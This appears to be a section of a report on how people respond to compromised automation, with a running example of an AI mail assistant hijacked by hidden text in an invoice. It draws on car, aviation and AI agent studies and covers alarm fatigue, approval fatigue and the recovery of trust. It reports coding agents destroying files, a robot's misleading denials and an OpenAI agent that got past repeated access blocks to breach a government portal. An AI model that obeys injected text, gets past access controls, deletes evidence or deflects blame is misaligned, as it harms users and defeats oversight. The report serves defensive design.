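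The study did not measure trust, so it is unclear whether the drivers who carried on still trusted the car or kept going despite doubts. A warning would have to give drivers who trusted the car a reason to doubt it, but tell those who already had doubts what to do.

People who are busy with something else also react more slowly. Ban and Jeon (2025), in *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, tested 45 people in a simulated level 4 car, which does not need constant supervision. Participants had zero, one or two side tasks. After an attack, those with any side task knew less about the road conditions, responded later and took longer to look at the critical information. The delays were longest for those with two tasks. Attacks that affected safety also demanded more mental effort than those that did not.

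Those people had done nothing wrong by looking away, since a level 4 car is meant to allow it. Their reliance was warranted until the attack, but it caused the delay. An employee who delegates her mail so that she can do other work is in the same position, which is another reason for the platform to hold suspicious messages before it alerts her.

### Warnings, training and a rule to follow

Two experiments tested whether warnings or prior instruction could get drivers who noticed an attack to act on it. The first, *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (Parker, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), divided 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 into four groups of eight. One group received about ten minutes of training on cyber-attacks and how to respond to them, one saw and heard warnings in the car, one had both and one had neither. All of them then drove in a simulator, with one of three attacks on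 each drive: a siren played, two warning lights came on, or the car repeatedly changed lanes by itself.

Drivers looked at the warnings, but warnings alone did not reliably make them pull over, whereas training did. Based on the paper's statistical model, the odds of pulling over were about 6.6 times as high with training as with neither measure, and about 52 times as high with both. With only eight people in each group, the exact multiples mean little, but the increase is clear.

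The wording may explain part of the warnings' failure. For the siren and the dashboard lights, the message said only that the driver might be distracted and might lose some comfort and convenience. It didn't mention an attack or recommend any action. Only the lane-change message told the driver to slow down and prepare to pull over. The experiment therefore compared training that included instructions with warnings that mostly had none.

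Parker and colleagues found that trained drivers were more likely to pull over whichever attack they faced. Their only drive without an attack came before the training, so they may have learned to stop whenever the car did something odd rather than to recognise attacks. *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, which describes another simulator experiment, provides some evidence that training can also improve attention. Drivers who received real training looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily than those given a placebo programme.

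The other experiment took place on a real road. *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025) describes how 50 people drove a 26,000-pound-class truck while researchers attacked its instrument display. A control group had no warning, a second group had been warned that the truck might be attacked, and a third had received both this warning and a short protocol for responding. A journal article on the same study, *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, reports the same main results.

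Drivers in the control group took 30.3 seconds on average to react. Those who knew about the threat took 16.1 seconds, and those who also had the protocol took 7.5 seconds. Everyone with the protocol stopped, but only 9% of ordinary drivers in the control group did. That is close to Aliebrahimi's result for the flickering panel, where nobody who noticed it stopped. Ordinary drivers travelled 224 metres during the attack with the protocol, compared with 828 metres in the control group.

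Professional drivers, such as truckers, bus drivers and firefighters, needed the protocol less. In the control group, 83% of them stopped without any advance information, though that percentage is rough because each group had only six or seven of these drivers. They may already have had a rule for failed instruments, whereas the technical professionals in HAT-Lab had no similar rule for a misbehaving agent.

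The drivers heard about the threat just before they set off, in the truck that the researchers were about to attack. Real warnings are rarely so timely, and someone who took a course six months earlier would probably react more slowly. The study also didn't test drivers' responses to an ordinary electrical fault, so it can't show whether the protocol helped people recognise an attack.

Under this protocol, a driver whose instruments have failed should stop whether the cause is a hacker or a blown fuse, so the driver doesn't have to decide how far to trust the truck before acting. An operator could give users of a mail assistant a similar rule, such as "If it does something you didn't ask for, pause it and call the security desk." They could follow it without knowing whether the assistant had been attacked or had made a mistake.

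## False alarms and repeated warnings

A rule such as "pause it and call the security desk" is easy to follow once. The drivers and pilots in the simulator studies faced only a few attacks each, but if the mail assistant's detector raises an alarm twice a week, usually over a newsletter, the employee has to keep following the rule after dozens of calls that led to nothing.

After false alarms, people may stop believing later ones and respond more slowly or not at all, which is called the cry-wolf effect. They may also stop noticing an alarm because attention to a repeated sight or sound fades, which psychologists call habituation. Habituation happens even when every warning is true, so a more accurate detector won't necessarily prevent it. A more eye-catching design won't make people believe an alarm that has usually been wrong.

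### Whether false alarms or misses do more damage

People tend to answer alarms about as often as they expect them to be true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and sounded alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms.

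This misses attacks that the detector caught, although it looks like good calibration. In the earlier example, one alarm in twelve was real. An employee who checked one in twelve at random would look at about 90 of the 1,089 alarms and find about seven of the 90 attacks the detector had caught. If nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, she should check all of them or none, depending on how much harm an attack could do.

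Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance suggests that false alarms and misses should have separate effects. False alarms should make people slower to act when an alarm sounds, while misses should make them check more when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while using automated alerts to help them monitor a simulated system for faults. Alerts prone to misses appeared to affect only reliance, while alerts prone to false alarms affected both and hurt overall performance more.

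One possible reason that false alarms do more harm than misses is that people notice them more easily, since a false alarm interrupts them and a miss may pass unseen. Rice and McCarley (2011) removed this difference in *Effects of Response Bias and Judgment Framing on Operator Use of an Automated Aid in a Target Detection Task*. Participants screened simulated X-rays of baggage. A text message gave the aid's verdict on each bag, and a second message gave feedback afterwards, so both kinds of error were equally visible. False alarms still led to worse performance and less use of the aid than misses did. The gap narrowed when the researchers framed false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements.

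These results measure how well people work with an imperfect aid, but not how much harm each error does. A missed attack on the mail assistant could lose the company its contracts, while a false alarm could waste a few minutes. The accuracy figures from such experiments also don't apply directly here. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined 20 studies and found that aids below about 70% reliability were worse than none. The detector in the earlier example is well above that threshold, at about 99% accuracy, but most of its alarms are false.

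In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined whether working air traffic controllers had learned to ignore warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Of the 495 alerts they studied, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

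Controllers can judge each alert because they already see both aircraft on their screens. Many false alerts also involve aircraft that are fairly close, so they still direct attention to something worth watching. The employee's situation is closer to that of the students in the laboratory. She usually can't see the text that set off the detector, and if it was a newsletter about hacking, it posed no danger to her.

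### Attention fades even when warnings are true

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) observed habituation directly in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* by using fMRI to measure people's brain activity as they saw repeated security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with each repetition. The drop was smaller for a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. A second experiment, which tracked people's mouse movements, also found an advantage for the changing design.

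A weaker brain response to repeated warnings doesn't prove that people behave less safely, so in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for longer and in ordinary life. Brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week showed that attention declined and partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people saw permission warnings when they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings much less as the weeks passed, but the decline was considerably slower among people whose warnings changed appearance.

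Habituation can also spread from one message to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had got used to an ordinary software notification paid less attention to a new security warning, and that the size of the drop depended on how closely the two resembled each other. An assistant that uses the same box and buttons for "Send this reply?" and "This email may have hijacked the assistant" trains its user to dismiss the second message every time she approves the first.

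Rare warnings may escape much of this. Google's redesigned certificate warning kept its effect for months, perhaps because most people seldom saw it.

### False terrain warnings on airline flights

GPS spoofing has exposed airline crews to repeated false warnings for about three years. The basic part of an airliner's terrain warning system measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter and does not need GPS. The look-ahead part compares the aircraft's GPS position with a stored map to warn of a mountain well before the aircraft reaches it. When counterfeit signals give the wrong position or altitude, the look-ahead part can give a "pull up" warning when there is no terrain ahead.

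OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who work in international flight operations, had 950 of them contribute to its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). Spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in early 2024 and about 1,500 a day by that summer. With few exceptions, it came from states involved in regional conflicts, and the group found no attack aimed at a particular civilian aircraft. Crews still received the kind of false alarms that a deliberate attacker might send.

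According to OPSGROUP, false terrain warnings became so common that crews distrusted them and reacted late. The group worried that pilots would also take genuine warnings less seriously, including those from the basic part of the terrain warning system, which spoofing does not affect. Crews also described what the report calls spoofing fatigue. One commented, "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting." Some had missed valid warnings about other problems among the many messages that spoofing set off.

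This is consistent with the cry-wolf effect, but the evidence comes from crews' and controllers' accounts, not measured reaction times. About 70% of the nearly 2,000 people who answered the group's survey rated their concern about flight safety as very high or extreme. People who were already worried may have been more likely to answer.

Obeying a false warning is also risky. Spoofing caused 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs that crews had not coordinated with controllers, according to one air traffic control centre's reports for the first seven months of 2024. A sudden climb can bring an aircraft close to traffic above it. Some crews who pulled up at cruising altitude, where the engines have little power to spare, saw their speed fall rapidly towards a stall.

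GPS spoofing can affect an aircraft's systems after the false signal ends. A GPS receiver may appear to have recovered while it still holds false values, and OPSGROUP found that the terrain warning system does not work correctly after spoofing even if the GPS signal returns. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international federation of pilots' associations, warns that effects may appear on the aircraft's next flight. It also lists the dangers that a pilot who has received false warnings will disregard a real one and that a real warning will never sound.

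Crews therefore need to change both their compliance and their reliance. A pilot who doubts the look-ahead alarm but still assumes that silence means the way is clear has changed only compliance. Reliance is harder to correct through experience, because hundreds of flights with a silent, broken warning system will end safely if they never come near a mountain.

The warnings continued in 2024 and 2025, according to Thai Airways figures in Treeriya's *Operational Challenges and Best Practices in Managing GNSS RFI*. The airline counted spoofing on 499 of 2,793 flights, or 17.9%, and recorded 255 "pull up" warnings among the effects of GPS interference. Aircraft were cruising in 82% of the events in which they lost GPS or received false signals. The presentation doesn't explain how the airline chose the 2,793 flights, so the 17.9% figure may not apply to all its flights.

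The European aviation regulator EASA and the airline association IATA reported in June 2025 that GPS signal losses rose 220% between 2021 and 2024. Lost signals are not always a sign of spoofing. *Aircraft Fake Signals Increasing* (2026), a Marathi-language newspaper report from Pudhari News, describes "pull up" warnings as frequent and worrying in airline cockpits.

### When a crew may switch off the warning

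Pilots can switch off the look-ahead part of the terrain warning system. OPSGROUP advises doing so at cruising altitude in a spoofing area, but only if the airline's procedures allow it. The highest mountain on Earth is about 29,000 feet high, so a terrain alarm at 35,000 feet is almost certainly false. Obeying it could stall the aircraft or injure passengers who aren't wearing seatbelts.

The balance is reversed near the ground. On approach in cloud, a terrain alarm might be true, and ignoring it could kill everyone on board, while climbing usually uses only extra time and fuel. In the simulator study of A320 pilots, those who switched the system off on approach mostly had good evidence of where they were. Pilots who switch it off because the last ten alarms were false don't have that evidence to judge the next one. OPSGROUP points out that winter makes this worse, because bad weather hides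 the ground from pilots who might otherwise check the alarm by looking outside.

The group's advice includes several safeguards against inhibition becoming a habit:

- Crews should discuss before the flight, and again before the approach, how they will respond to each type of alert. They should still obey every basic alert without delay.
- When they change settings for a spoofing area, they should set reminders to change them back. The reminders should depend on reaching a place, not a time, because spoofing can alter the aircraft's clock.
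- They should wait for a period of normal GPS readings, such as ten minutes, before treating the spoofing as over.
- After landing, they should record the spoofing in the aircraft's technical log so that engineers do a full reset.

Crews also need to know what each switch does. Many believed that stopping the flight computer from using GPS would protect the terrain warning system, but the two receive GPS data separately. Crews who believed this would be unprepared for the alarm.

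Procedures were slow to arrive. In 2024, much of the guidance was in company memos, some of it incorrect, and some crews invented their own methods. In those conditions, outsiders have trouble telling a justified inhibition of a warning from a dangerous one, because crews press the same button in both cases.

The mail assistant needs a similar distinction. If the detector keeps flagging a security newsletter, the company could exempt that newsletter's verified sender for a month, provided the assistant has no permission to send the newsletter's contents anywhere. Turning off the detector for all mail would also stop the false alarms, but it would remove the warning about the poisoned invoice. The exemption should expire automatically, and the screen should show when it is active, as a cockpit shows an inhibited alert.

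### Approving without looking

AI agents request approval far more often than terrain warnings sound, and most of the requests are for harmless actions. People who tire of these requests may click "allow" without reading them, which is called approval fatigue.

Public complaints show some of the consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as erasing a drive or leaking a password. Another 49 were demonstrated attacks, and 83 were weaknesses with no known effect yet.

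The researchers counted user review as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode". In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Some reports fell into both groups.

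Zhong and colleagues found that the model's own behaviour contributed to 168 reports and the software around it to 218, so users were not the main cause. Only 21 reports involved prompt injection, so most describe mistakes rather than attacks. The collection can't show how often careless approval leads to harm, because nobody publishes a report when an approved command works as intended.

Strict controls sometimes made things worse because people turned them off entirely to get a legitimate task done, as with the terrain warning. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

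Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and that this defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

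More than three quarters of people (76.6%) said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Focusing on these requests is sensible when time is short, but it protects less against an attacker, who can make a harmful request look expected. These are also self-reports from volunteers, and people probably overestimate how carefully they read.

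Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests among users of Anthropic's Claude Code. This doesn't prove fatigue, because an attentive person would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. But when users approve almost everything, their approvals give little information about what they want. The researchers warn designers of systems that learn from past choices not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. A user who has clicked "allow" forty times in a hurry may still want the agent to ask.

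### Writing the rules in advance

If repeated questions wear people out, one solution is to ask them only once. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the agent's assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

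One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI reviewer let some actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Excess actions approved when asked | Excess actions blocked in total | Time spent |
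|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| An AI reviewer, then the user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People with their own rules received fewer requests but stopped fewer of the excess actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until the action came up. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The difference from the group that approved every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the group with an AI reviewer was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

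Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the higher approval rate. The study took about 11 minutes, and the group with the most requests refused the largest share of excess actions. People who had written rules may have felt they had already set a limit, but the experiment did not test their reasons. The groups also judged slightly different sets of requests. Someone who chose "never" for private information no longer saw those requests, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with.

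The AI reviewer's results also fit poorly with a simple cry-wolf account. Seven requests in 18 deserved a refusal when users saw every action, compared with seven in ten with the reviewer. If people adjusted to how often a request signalled a problem, users with the reviewer should have been more suspicious, but they refused no more of the excess actions. However, users had little chance to learn how often requests signalled a problem, because the session was short and they apparently got no feedback during it on which actions had exceeded the task.

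All three groups reported a high sense of control, so a company that judged its permission system by that measure would not have noticed that one group was letting through more than half of the excess actions.

### Fewer alerts

Reducing the number of alerts helps only if people make better decisions about the ones that remain, and Yan's experiment shows that they don't always do so. Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more attacks through without an alert. Letting the system take reversible actions without asking avoids that trade-off, as long as someone can still undo them.

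Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can restore the earlier version. Some actions, such as reading a password, can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before allowing access to sensitive files. The prompt shows the file's name, which is easier to judge than a line of code.

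The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged the user's files. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, but the changes were still pending the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and completed about as many tasks.

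A program answered the requests in these tests, so the tests show that the system asks less often but not whether people answer better. A tired user might also accept the final list of changes without reading it. Still, it is easier to do one careful review at the end than to answer dozens of requests carefully, and mistakes don't reach the real files before that review.

The employee could likewise review the messages that the mail server is holding in one batch, instead of answering a question about each.

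### Graded and varied alerts

Graded alerts can limit how much false alarms undermine the most important ones. Sorkin and colleagues used likelihood displays that graded alarms by probability. Salerno and colleagues suggest grading permission requests by whether the user can undo the action. Airline crews in spoofing areas have to grade alerts by source, obeying basic terrain warnings and responding to look-ahead warnings according to altitude and procedure. They rely on memory and training to do this, so a crew under stress could confuse the two types of warning.

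The lower grade should be worded carefully, because Rice and McCarley's result suggests that false alarms do less harm when they do not look like outright errors. A low-level notice could read, "This email contains text that resembles instructions to an AI assistant." This is true even of a newsletter that quotes an attack, so the employee has less reason to conclude that the detector is broken. She will probably ignore many such notices, which is acceptable if the platform has already blocked any serious consequence. The weakness is that an attacker will try to have a dangerous action given the lower grade.

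Of the remedies for habituation, varying a warning's appearance has the best direct evidence, including the three-week field experiment. But it doesn't make the warning more credible. A pilot who hears "pull up" has certainly noticed it, and if the warning is based on a false position, changing the voice would not correct the error. Variation could also make forgery easier, because the employee can't recognise a fake alert by its appearance if genuine ones look different every time. An operator could keep the alert in the same protected strip outside the conversation and vary only the layout or colour of its contents. Red, amber and green would have to keep their meanings, which limits how much the colour could vary.

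The most useful way to vary warnings may be to state the specific facts of each event. A warning such as "An invoice from Hartwell Supplies tried to send 14 contracts" differs from last week's because the event was different, and it gives the employee something to check. Nobody appears to have tested whether including such facts slows habituation to AI warnings as much as changing their design does.

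### Telling people whether an alert was right

Without feedback, the employee is likely to assume an alert was false if nothing visible happened afterward, even if the alert stopped a real theft. The security desk could correct this with a short message telling her that Tuesday's alert was a false alarm triggered by a newsletter and that Thursday's prevented a fraudulent transfer.

The evidence for feedback is indirect. Participants in Rice and McCarley's experiment received feedback after every trial, and false alarms still hurt their performance more than misses did. If only one alert in twelve is real, the employee will learn from accurate feedback that the other eleven are false, and her trust in any single alert should fall. An operator that wants people to act on every alert would have to improve the detector or make alerts very quick and easy to act on.

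The desk must also base its verdict on an investigation. An attacker may have deleted the evidence, as the mail agent did in HAT-Lab, so finding nothing doesn't prove that the alarm was false. If the desk can't tell whether an alert was false, it should record the alert as unresolved.

After flying through GPS jamming or spoofing, Thai Airways crews record it in the technical log, and the next crew check the log before departure, according to Treeriya. The next crew then know to expect trouble from a system that may look normal. This works only if crews keep recording these events, and some of the pilots who spoke to OPSGROUP had already stopped reporting because of spoofing fatigue.

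## Disclosure and the recovery of trust

Recording a compromise warns the next user, as when airline crews record GPS spoofing, but someone also has to decide when the system is fit to use again. The employee has to decide this after her mail assistant obeys the hidden text in the Hartwell Supplies invoice.

Her IT security desk first has to repair the assistant by deleting the invoice, any notes the assistant saved from it and any settings the assistant changed. Then the desk has to show that the repair worked, for example by sending the assistant a harmless copy of the invoice and checking the mail server's log. Finally, the desk has to persuade her to use the assistant again.

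The desk can do any of these without the others. For example, it may repair the assistant but offer no evidence, or send a convincing message about a repair that failed. She should base her trust on evidence that the repair worked. Without it, she has no reason to return, even if the repair succeeded or the message is persuasive.

### After a faultless drive

Lim, Prendez and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Cybersecurity Attacks on Human Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Operations*, tested the recovery of trust most directly. Forty people took three drives in a simulated autonomous car. The first was normal, attacks disrupted the second, and the third was faultless. One group received a notice that the weakness had been fixed. Trust fell after the attacks and had not returned to its original level after the faultless drive. The notice brought no significant benefit. Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and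 colleagues, in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (2026), describe the recovery as only partial.

The experiment split 40 people between two groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the notice. The drivers' lingering doubt may also have been reasonable. An attacker who still had access to the car could have done nothing on the third drive, and a notice alone gives a driver no way to check the fix.

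A short run without problems is weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose the mail assistant's employee thinks there is a 30% chance that the repair failed, and that a failed repair would cause a visible problem on one working day in 20. After ten working days without a problem, the chance that it failed is still about 20%. If the desk instead spends an afternoon running a test that catches 90% of failed repairs and never rejects a sound one, and the assistant passes, the chance drops to about 4%.

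After an attack, a deliberate test is therefore usually worth more than a week of normal service.

### How a company's response affects trust

Marcinkiewicz and colleagues studied what people think of a company after an attack on its self-driving car. In three online experiments, participants read a review with star ratings for ten features, then watched an animated journey from inside the car. The researchers set the rating for one feature, "cyber readiness" (the car's ability to prevent, detect and respond to an attack), at 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars out of 5.

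The car dealt safely with four buses. At the fifth, its dashboard flashed and a warning beeped, and the researchers explained that this was a cyber-attack. Participants then read one of two accounts of the company's response. In the good one, the company followed its emergency plan, isolated the incident, promptly informed the authorities and its customers, and offered compensation. In the poor one, it had no plan and did none of these things.

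The first experiment had 163 participants in the UK. They ranked cyber readiness last of the ten features, and many did not understand what "cyber" meant. The researchers therefore defined every feature in the next two experiments, one with 155 people in the UK and the other with 155 in Japan. Cyber readiness ranked fifth in both.

The table gives average scores out of 100. The figures after the attack for the first experiment combine the three readiness groups.

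| | UK, first experiment | UK, second experiment | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car before the journey | 79.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Trust in the car afterwards, good response | 43.5 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| Trust in the car afterwards, poor response | 24.5 | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| Trust in the company afterwards, good response | 47.7 | 37.7 | 48.2 |
| Trust in the company afterwards, poor response | 18.2 | 20.1 | 27.0 |
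| Company most to blame, good response | 55.7 | 57.5 | 49.3 |
| Company most to blame, poor response | 69.8 | 70.6 | 57.9 |

In all three experiments, a good response from the company left trust in it 18 to 30 points higher than a poor response did, but did not bring trust back to its original level.

The readiness rating had a less consistent effect. In the first experiment, a low rating reduced people's initial trust in the company, but this difference disappeared once the journey began. When the researchers defined the term, the rating affected initial trust in both the car and the company. Just after the attack, people trusted a car with the top rating 5.9 points more than one with the lowest. By the end, British participants who had seen the lowest rating put their trust in the company at 17.0 out of 100, compared with 37.4 for Japanese participants.

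A high rating did little to preserve trust in a company that then responded badly. In the first experiment, such a company ended with a trust score of 17.2, about the same as the 16.0 for a company with the lowest rating that also responded badly.

People can reasonably trust a company more if it has a plan and tells its customers promptly, because this is evidence of competence and honesty. But neither account said whether the company had fixed the weakness that let the attacker in, and people who read about the good response still trusted the car 11 to 19 points more. Some of that extra trust may be justified, since a company that can isolate an attack is probably better at repairs too, but an offer of compensation doesn't make the car any safer.

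The answers about blame have a similar problem. Participants said who was most to blame for the attack occurring, but the company responded only afterwards, so its response can't have been a cause. Participants may have inferred that a company with no emergency plan also had weak security. The difference in blame largely disappeared when the researchers controlled for how appropriate participants found the response.

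The experiments changed all four parts of the response together, so they can't show whether speed, openness or money mattered most. They also didn't include a second journey, so they show how far trust had fallen by the end of the session, but not whether it later recovered.

The UNSW press article *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* makes the much stronger claim that research in the UK and Japan, with emerging evidence from Australia, found that most people tested would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack. The published experiments by Marcinkiewicz and colleagues contain no such figure. In the first experiment, average willingness to use any self-driving car fell from 49.8 to 42.6 out of 100, while trust in self-driving cars in general rose from 36.6 to 41.1.

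### Explanations, apologies and denials

A system can also try to win back trust by explaining itself. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of message in an online hospital game. For each of 60 deliveries, players let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it remotely. Robots working alone succeeded 75% of the time. The messages displayed after a failure included an explanation, an apology with a promise, and a denial such as "I didn't make a mistake."

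The researchers fit a model to data from 16 people. In the model, trust is either high or low and affects whether a player sends the robot alone. The table gives the model's estimates of how trust changed after each event.

| After the delivery | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with no message | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
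| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial best prevented a loss of trust, and a long explanation was the message that best restored it. A successful delivery restored more trust than any message did. The study had so few participants that small differences between the messages mean little.

But the game's scoring rules suggest that players should not have trusted the robots so much in the first place. A successful solo delivery earned 50 points, a failed one cost 100, and steering the robot by hand always earned 30. At a 75% success rate, a solo delivery was worth 12.5 points on average:

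0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5

The instructions asked players to get the highest score, and to do that they should have steered every time. A solo delivery would have been better only if the robots succeeded more than about 87% of the time. Steering took more effort, so some players may have accepted a lower score to avoid it. For the others, losing trust after a failure corrected their judgment of the robots, and denial was the message most likely to prevent that correction.

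The long explanations had a related flaw. One blamed a smudged camera and said that a staff member had cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again". Players could not check this. The success rate stayed at 75% whatever the robots said, so any trust the message restored did not reflect better performance.

Mangalindan and colleagues reject denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault. They see no ethical problem with a truthful denial, such as a robot explaining that nobody was there to receive the medicine. But a denial from the employee's mail assistant would be worth little until she confirmed it with the supplier or in the mail log.

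Denial also worked best on people whose trust was already high, who are the least likely to check. An operator that judges its messages by how many users come back may therefore choose the most misleading one. A better measure is whether users return to systems that work and avoid those that don't. Testing a message this way would require both real and failed repairs, as the approval study by Hossain and colleagues included both legitimate and malicious requests. None of the recovery experiments described here included both kinds of repair.

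### When to tell people, and in what words

Research on data breaches gives some guidance on timing and wording, though it concerns stolen customer data rather than hijacked AI. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues summarise three such studies. Muzatko and Bansal (2018) found that delaying an announcement makes trust fall further at first and harder to repair later. According to Strzelecki and Rizun (2022), customers are often willing to stay if the company is open and contacts them early. Bentley and Ma (2020) tested different parts of an apology and found that companies needed to do more than admit fault, with sincere emotion, a promise not to repeat the failure and an offer to put things right also mattering.

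People are right to trust a company less if it delays disclosing a compromise. The delay is evidence that the company either couldn't detect the problem or chose not to mention it, and it leaves customers less time to protect themselves. If an employee learns promptly that an AI assistant has misquoted a bank account number, she can stop the payment, but months later it may be too late.

An early notice will usually contain less information, because the investigation has only begun. The desk can send a short notice at once, marking what it doesn't yet know and giving a time for the next update. It should be careful with reassurance in that first message, because "We have found no evidence that anyone read your mail" means little if nobody has looked at the log yet.

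The findings on apologies carry the same risk as those on denial, because a company can write a sincere-sounding apology whether or not it has repaired anything. An offer to put things right is better evidence if customers can see the company carry it out.

### Three real disclosures

Three incidents at AI companies show how disclosure works in practice. In one, somebody tampered with an AI system. In the other two, an AI system misbehaved towards outsiders without having been hijacked.

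| Incident | Type | When it happened | When the affected organisation learned of it | When the public received an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok | Tampering with an AI system | 14 May 2025 | xAI ran the system itself | 15 May 2025, from xAI |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Intrusion by an OpenAI agent | 19 June 2026 | Email sent 10 September, 83 days later | 24 September 2026, from the Australian government |
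| False tip to Philadelphia police | Misbehaviour by an Anthropic model | 18 July 2026 | 7 October, 81 days later | 9 October 2026 |

#### Grok's instructions

For a few hours in May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. One user had asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI later said someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

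xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted this explanation, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports. By then, someone had deleted many of the replies. That spared new readers, but it also removed evidence that earlier readers could have used to see which answers the change had affected.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where IT-Online says the public could review each change and comment on it. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

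Outsiders could confirm from its replies that Grok had behaved strangely. They could also read the prompts published on GitHub, though this didn't prove that Grok was running on them. They had only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. The explanation may have been true both times, but like the robot's denial, it moved responsibility away from the company. The second incident also suggests that any fix made after the first was not enough.

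In July 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A rule against unauthorised changes does not prevent harm from changes the company approves. Users who had returned to Grok because of the measures announced in May therefore needed to know what those measures covered.

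People noticed the May change quickly because it was crude. If it had slanted only answers about South African politics, users might have taken months to notice, and they would have needed to know exactly when it began.

#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme. It got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page.

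Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

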